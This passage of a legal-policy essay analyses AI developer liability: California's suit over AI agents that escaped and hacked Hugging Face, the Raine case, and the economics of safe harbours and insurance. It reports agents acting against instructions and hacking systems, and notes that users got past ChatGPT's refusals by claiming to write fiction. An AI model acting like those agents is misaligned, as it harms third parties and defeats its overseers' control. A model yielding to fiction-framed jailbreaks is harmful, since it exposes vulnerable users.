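OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general, which contradicts the allegation of stonewalling.

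Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar incidents, but under *The T.J. Hooper* this is not a defence. It may even help the state, because a danger that the whole industry has identified is foreseeable. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports testimony to Congress by METR, the research nonprofit, that many leading companies mostly rely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts telling the models how to behave. OpenAI could cite this as normal practice, but a judge who followed Hand's reasoning would ask what better containment would have cost.

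OpenAI's improvements since July probably can't be used to prove that it was negligent before, because California, like most states, excludes such evidence to avoid discouraging repairs. The improvements could affect the injunction, since a court has less reason to order changes a company has already made.

The nuisance claim looks more vulnerable. When a Hawaii resident sued OpenAI over its safety commitments, the company argued that public nuisance does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). That argument fits California's case less well, because Hugging Face was attacked and the models were not products on sale. But most Californians have not been harmed so far, and the order Bonta wants mainly concerns future attacks. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies.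 A California appeals court applied it in 2017 to companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid manufacturer.

### Other suits over the same failures

A public interest law nonprofit has separately sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. Four days before Bonta filed, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The group wants a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

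The nonprofits rely on the fact that no known defence is complete. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know there is no reliable way to control their systems and are making them more capable anyway. If a court accepted this, how well a company tested its systems would hardly matter, because the company would be at fault for continuing to develop them at all. A judge would probably be reluctant to stop an industry on that basis when legislatures have chosen to regulate it instead. The plaintiffs must also show that they themselves lost money or property, which California requires of private parties but not of its attorney general. Organisations can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that they had to divert resources to respond to the conduct they are challenging.

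The other states' suits mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Florida Attorney General sued in June 2026, alleging deceptive practices and a public nuisance, and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate complaints on 14 October that share lawyers and long identical passages. Most of the other states' suits, as Vinyas reads them, use the escaped agents mainly as evidence that OpenAI deceived its customers, whereas Bonta treats the owners of the hacked systems and the general public as the victims. Some states want OpenAI to stop evaluating or developing new models until third parties have verified its guardrails. If a judge granted that, OpenAI would face a stricter testing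 duty than any US legislature has imposed on the industry.

### When the user gets round the safeguards

*Raine v. OpenAI* is more relevant to jailbreaks. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco Superior Court for wrongful death, negligence, strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, and unfair competition, according to MLex's *OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI cut safety testing of the model he used to one week to launch it before a competitor.

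In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed, among other things, his misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed to terms of use that forbid users to bypass its safeguards and require minors to have a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. His parents accept that he sometimes got past refusals by claiming to be writing a story, but allege that ChatGPT itself suggested this.

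Misuse is a narrow defence to strict liability in California. The state's standard jury instructions require misuse so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Presenting a request as fiction is among the oldest and best-known ways to jailbreak a chatbot, so a developer that red-teams its models will have seen it many times, and one that doesn't will struggle to explain why it didn't test for it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce damages if the jury assigns part of the fault to the user, although jurors may be unwilling to assign much to a distressed teenager.

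The parents also have to persuade the court that product liability law applies to a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the companion service Character.AI to proceed, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is easy to classify as a defect in the app. A safeguard that fails when the user mentions a novel is harder to classify, because the flaw is in the design but the harm comes through the chatbot's words. *Raine* remains undecided, and no court appears to have published a ruling on whether bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards relieves OpenAI of liability.

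## Should meeting the duty protect a developer from liability?

Courts in the EU and the US generally count compliance with a safety law in a developer's favour but rarely treat it as a complete defence. Legislatures could go further. Texas has done so for developers that discover a violation through testing, but only against claims by the state. Whether legislatures should do this depends on what the defence would cover. Even if a developer met every legal duty, an attack may still raise separate questions about whether the state can fine it, whether it must compensate the victims, and whether it did anything wrong.

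### Fines, damages and blame

In the earlier example, a developer ran every required test, and a stranger then shut down a hospital's computers with the help of a new jailbreak.

The state should not fine a developer that did what the law required. If the required tests were too weak, lawmakers can strengthen them. A regulator may still need to order the developer to fix the model, but that protects the public without punishing anyone. The question is harder under an open standard, such as the EU's "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, because a developer that runs the usual tests may still not comply.

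Damages are different, because somebody has to bear the loss even if nobody deserves punishment. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil points out that people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers must compensate anyone they injure, however careful they were. He wants to treat frontier AI in much the same way. The hospital did not choose the risk and earned nothing from the model, so a court could reasonably make the developer pay without accusing it of wrongdoing.

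Blame depends on what people at the company knew and could have done. If engineers proposed an inexpensive filter that would have stopped the attack, and a manager dropped it because no law required it, complying with the law is a poor excuse. A company that used every known defence but filed its safety framework a week late has broken the law, but that doesn't make it responsible for the attack. Even the most careful developer chooses to release its model knowing it cannot remove all the risk, so it is free of blame only if the benefits justified that risk.

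### The case for protection

With a compliance defence, developers would know in advance what they have to do. Negligence law requires reasonable care, but a jury decides what that meant only after something has gone wrong. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who thinks it premature to rely on existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) while norms for AI are still forming. Ausness's *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense* lists specificity and uniformity among the advantages of regulation.

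In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball objects to juries second-guessing expert regulators. His example is the weedkiller Roundup, which has cost its maker more than $10 billion in settlements and payouts even though US regulators had not classified it as carcinogenic. He argues that everyone would find it absurd if regulators had found the product dangerous and a jury had declared it safe.

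That argument is strongest where an expert agency has examined the product itself. California's SB 53 does not require any official to examine a model's safeguards, so a jury that found them inadequate would not be overruling an official's judgment. Fair notice also matters more for punishment than for compensation, since a company can often insure against uncertain liability for compensation.

Protection would also spare developers from paying for a risk that nobody can remove. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would keep useful models off the market, because a model can benefit many people who pay its developer nothing. Suppose a model that finds software flaws brings society $50 million in benefits, of which the developer earns $5 million, and causes $8 million in expected harm. Society gains from its release, but a developer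 that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $3 million and so wouldn't release it.

Ramakrishnan concludes from this that the law should prefer negligence to strict liability, not that it should grant immunity. Negligence law already excuses a developer that took every reasonable precaution. Weil considers this a weakness, because the victim gets nothing if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is too high. He cites a British judge, Lord Reid, who said in 1951 that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. The principle is sound, but a judge would find it much harder to apply to the release of a popular model than to a cricket ground.

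The best argument for protection is that developers have a reason not to look for weaknesses if they expect their findings to be used in court. A red-team report can help a claimant prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the danger. Proof of knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers one answer, safe harbours for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. Such companies could receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

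Test records can also help a developer, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls them "a crucial defense" in a lawsuit. And if the law requires testing and record-keeping, a developer can't stay ignorant by not testing. But it is easier for a law to make a company test than to make it try hard. A developer that fears what it might find could spend its required 200 hours on attacks it expects to fail. Some protection from liability for developers that search honestly is therefore useful even where testing is compulsory.

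### Precautions that no rule mentions

Shavell (2011), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage Of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, calls it a fallacy to argue, as defendants often do, that if regulators did not require a precaution, they must have considered it and decided it was unnecessary. If a fire code doesn't require restaurants to clear oily rags out of their closets, the most likely explanation is that its drafters never considered rags.

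Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that regulators are right to leave many precautions to the courts because courts can check them at lower expected cost. Suppose sprinklers cut a restaurant's risk of fire from 4% to 1%, and checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500. Inspectors would spend that on every restaurant they visit, while a court would check only after a fire. If the threat of a lawsuit persuades restaurants to install sprinklers, the expected cost of a court's check is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant. Inspecting restaurants at random narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Courts can therefore examine many more precautions than inspectors could at a reasonable cost, so Shavell concludes that meeting a regulation should not protect a company from negligence claims.

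His reasoning applies well to jailbreaks. Attackers can invent new methods faster than legislatures can pass laws, and a developer will often see which ones work before any regulator does. If passing the required tests guaranteed immunity, a developer that later learned of a new jailbreak could ignore it without risking a lawsuit. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that safe harbours for transparency or third-party checks would be historically unusual. They expect such protection to greatly reduce developers' incentives to take measures that the rules don't expressly require.

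Supporters can reply that the rules could be updated. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggests that companies or a standards body could set best practices, and that a developer that met them would effectively be safe from lawsuits. A company with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance. Developers would get clearer guidance than a jury gives, and a standards body could respond to a new jailbreak faster than a legislature. However, if that body required a costly safeguard only after every large developer had adopted it, the defence would protect an industry that was slow to improve, which courts can currently find negligent.

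Immunity also leaves the victim to pay for the harm. The hospital could buy its own insurance, which may be cheaper than suing, but it would then be paying for a risk that depends partly on safeguards only the developer can improve.

### The incentives in numbers

Immunity weakens a developer's incentives more if liability was working well before. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) explains why neither regulation nor liability is enough alone. Regulators don't know enough about each company's risks to set the right standard. Companies know more, but take too little care if their victims might not sue or if they can't afford to pay for all the harm.

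In the model, let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The best *x* for society minimises *x* + *p(x)h*. A company that faces only liability minimises *x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the probability that victims sue and *y* is the value of everything the company owns. It spends too little on care if *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*.

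Suppose an attack would do $100 million of harm. The required tests cut its yearly probability from 2% to 1.2%, and a further safeguard costing $0.3 million a year would cut it to 0.6%. The safeguard prevents $0.6 million in expected harm, twice its cost, so the developer should buy it. Whether it does depends on how much the safeguard reduces the developer's own expected payments:

| Rule for a developer that has run the required tests | Expected payments avoided each year | Worth $0.3 million to the developer? |
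|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | $0 | No |
| Pays for all harm and can afford it | $0.6 million | Yes |
| Same, but victims recover only half the time | $0.3 million | Breaks even |
| Must pay for all harm but has only $20 million | $0.12 million | No |
| Pays only if negligent and has only $20 million | At most $0.24 million | No |

With only $20 million to lose, the developer has too little reason to buy the safeguard under either liability rule, so the law has to require it directly. Even the basic tests would reduce this developer's expected payments by only $0.16 million if it were liable for all harm. If the tests cost more than that, the law would have to require them too.

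Negligence gives the poorer developer a stronger incentive than strict liability because buying the safeguard frees it from liability. Without the safeguard, it faces a 1.2% chance of losing $20 million, an expected loss of $0.24 million. A developer worth between $25 million and $50 million would buy the safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability. This advantage disappears if victims must prove that the missing safeguard would have stopped the attack, because the incentive then falls back to $0.12 million. Ramakrishnan argues for negligence in the context of far larger catastrophes. He adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its managers that better testing offers some protection from insolvency, which they could not do under strict liability.

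Immunity therefore weakens incentives most when the developer is rich enough to pay. Giving it to the $20 million developer would not change its decision about the safeguard, although the hospital would lose the $20 million it might have recovered. Even the largest developers might be in the same position if they caused a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role" and would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. The example supports Weil's view when the developer can pay for the harm, but otherwise it supports the case for regulation.

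Shavell's model also suggests that a legislature that removes effective liability should make its rules stricter. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), the working paper behind the 1984 article, gives an example in which companies would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident. If the law relies on regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If each company has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70, because liability makes most companies do more than the minimum. If each has $60,000 and victims sue only half the time, liability adds nothing and the best standard returns to $86.12. A safe harbour that merely requires developers to publish a safety plan gives up the benefit of liability without adding a stricter rule.

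Customers provide another incentive. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on a language model bear costs related to its safety, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model. A developer immune from liability might therefore still buy the $0.3 million safeguard to please its customers. But the hospital is not a customer, and its losses would affect the decision only if they damaged the developer's reputation.

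### Data-breach safe harbours

US states have tried this kind of bargain with companies that store personal data, which also face attackers whom no security measures can always stop. *Chapter 1354* of the Ohio Revised Code, in force since November 2018, gives companies a defence against tort claims that their failure to use reasonable security caused a data breach. To qualify, a company must prove that it had and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised industry framework and suited the company's size, activities and resources.

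Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists such laws in nine states, and the protection they give companies varies widely. Utah and Iowa offer defences much like Ohio's. Connecticut protects qualifying companies only from punitive damages, and Texas does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Tennessee and Nebraska block class actions unless the company was at least grossly negligent, and do not require it to follow a security framework.

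Two details of existing state laws would be useful in a law on AI. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Ohio gives companies a year to adopt revisions to their chosen framework, and Utah withholds its defence from some companies that had actual notice of a threat. A year would be far too long for jailbreaks, but a version of Utah's rule would stop a developer from relying on an old test result after someone had shown it a working attack.

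Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* objects that Ohio's law lets companies avoid compensating victims and encourages a race to the bottom. The group argues that good security depends on current best practices and the needs of each business, so companies might do only what the safe harbour requires. But supporters expected the promise of protection to persuade companies to improve weak security.

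No published study appears to have tested which side was right. Ohio's law is hard to evaluate because many companies operate in several states and would probably not redesign their security for one state. The spread of these laws shows that legislators like them, but not that they prevent breaches. The case for a similar law for AI is weaker still, because recognised cybersecurity frameworks contain detailed, well-tested controls, while methods for hardening models are much newer.

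### Between immunity and full liability

A rebuttable presumption of care, like the one in an earlier version of California's SB 813, is the mildest change. In the numerical example, the safeguard would prevent $0.6 million in expected claims if victims always won. If a presumption cut their chance of winning from 90% to 60%, the developer would still buy the safeguard because it would save $0.36 million in expected claims. At 40%, the safeguard would save only $0.24 million, and the developer wouldn't buy it. Courts should therefore give victims access to the test records, since a hospital would struggle to prove carelessness without knowing what the developer found.

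Protecting developers only from punitive damages leaves the victim's compensation intact, so a developer that can pay still has a $0.6 million incentive to take care. It also directly addresses the fear of red-team reports, since a record of what a developer knew can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan warns against abolishing these damages altogether, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care. If half of all victims never sue, for example, punitive damages can make up for the missing claims. Lawmakers could therefore limit the protection to developers that acted on what they found. A developer that ignored a serious weakness it knew about should not qualify.

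A stronger defence could require developers to have their models tested independently and to fix any flaws promptly. This would close the gap in Texas's law, which does not clearly require a developer to fix what it finds. An independent tester could also recommend the $0.3 million safeguard, and the developer would lose its protection if it refused without a good reason. But testers may not be very independent. Ramakrishnan points out that outside testing organisations rely on the leading developers' voluntary cooperation for access to their models, which gives them a reason not to offend those developers. A law that offered immunity for a good report would make this problem worse unless it also guaranteed access and stopped developers from choosing a lenient tester.

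Lawmakers could instead penalise developers that don't investigate risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that wrongfully injures someone without having hired competent, independent evaluators to investigate that kind of risk. He also suggests making directors personally liable in some catastrophic cases. These rules would encourage testing without reducing what victims receive, so they are a better starting point than immunity. However, extra damages would do little to deter a company that already couldn't pay the ordinary damages.

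Compulsory insurance would help with that problem. If the $20 million developer had to carry $100 million of cover, and its insurer charged a premium equal to the expected claims, the premium would be $1.2 million without the safeguard and $0.6 million with it. The developer would therefore buy the safeguard, and the hospital could recover its full loss. Insurance might also reduce another danger that Ramakrishnan describes, that a developer facing a ruinous claim takes even greater risks to earn enough to survive.

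Insurance premiums encourage developers to invest in effective safeguards only if insurers can tell whether the safeguards work. If an insurer charges every developer the same price, a careful company gains nothing by spending more, and being insured may make a careless one take even less care. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that insurers are already introducing AI liability products, but warns of this moral hazard unless liability depends partly on checks of how a system behaves. Nobody has much data on catastrophic attacks, so insurers may have to judge safeguards directly instead of relying on past claims.

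Insurance also cannot replace liability. Weil and Arnold explain that a company has no reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring, and that if the law forces it to buy a policy anyway, premiums stop tracking risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes insurance as how the liability system works in practice. It argues that if AI insurers are very effective at reducing a type of harm, that is a reason to make developers more liable for it. Ball suggests collective cover for disasters too large for any single insurer, like the nuclear industry's federally supported scheme.

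### How much protection each kind of duty can justify

A compliance defence is easiest to justify when the rule specifies how much safety is enough and a regulator enforces it. A rule that sets only a minimum cannot settle whether the developer should have done more.

Meeting a duty to reach a set result could therefore justify the most protection. Suppose a public body attacks each model with secret, regularly updated methods, and sets a maximum success rate for those attacks after weighing the burden of stricter safeguards. A developer that passes has a good claim to a strong presumption that it took reasonable care against the risks the test covered. But a chemical weapons test reveals little about whether a model resists instructions hidden in email, and an old result should not protect a developer that has since learned of a new attack. Meeting China's pass rates would not justify this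 protection, because providers can write their own test questions. Even an excellent test would justify complete immunity from damages only if insurance or a public fund paid the victims.

Meeting a duty to follow a process should give a developer less protection, because it can follow every step and still leave out a worthwhile safeguard. Honest compliance should normally protect it from fines for the attack, and also from punitive damages if it fixed serious weaknesses promptly. If independent testers chose the attacks and had full access to the model, a rebuttable presumption that the developer took due care would also be reasonable. Complete immunity would not be, because it would again remove the threat of claims that gives the developer a reason to buy the $0.3 million safeguard.

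Meeting a disclosure duty justifies the least protection, because a developer can accurately describe a poor plan. An audit of whether it followed that plan adds little to the case for protection. METR (2026) says one such statutory audit checks whether the developer followed the required processes, "but not whether the models are safe".

Research on data breaches gives further reason for caution. Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law requiring companies to report breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systematic evidence that these laws reduced breaches. One possible reason is that customers don't punish companies much. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no evidence that a US retailer lost revenue after a large breach. That study covers only one retailer,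 and safety frameworks differ from breach notices because they come before the harm. Publishing a framework may also help regulators and competitors learn what works. But publishing an accurate account of weak safeguards should protect a developer only from penalties for failing to disclose, and the developer should still have to defend the safeguards themselves in court.
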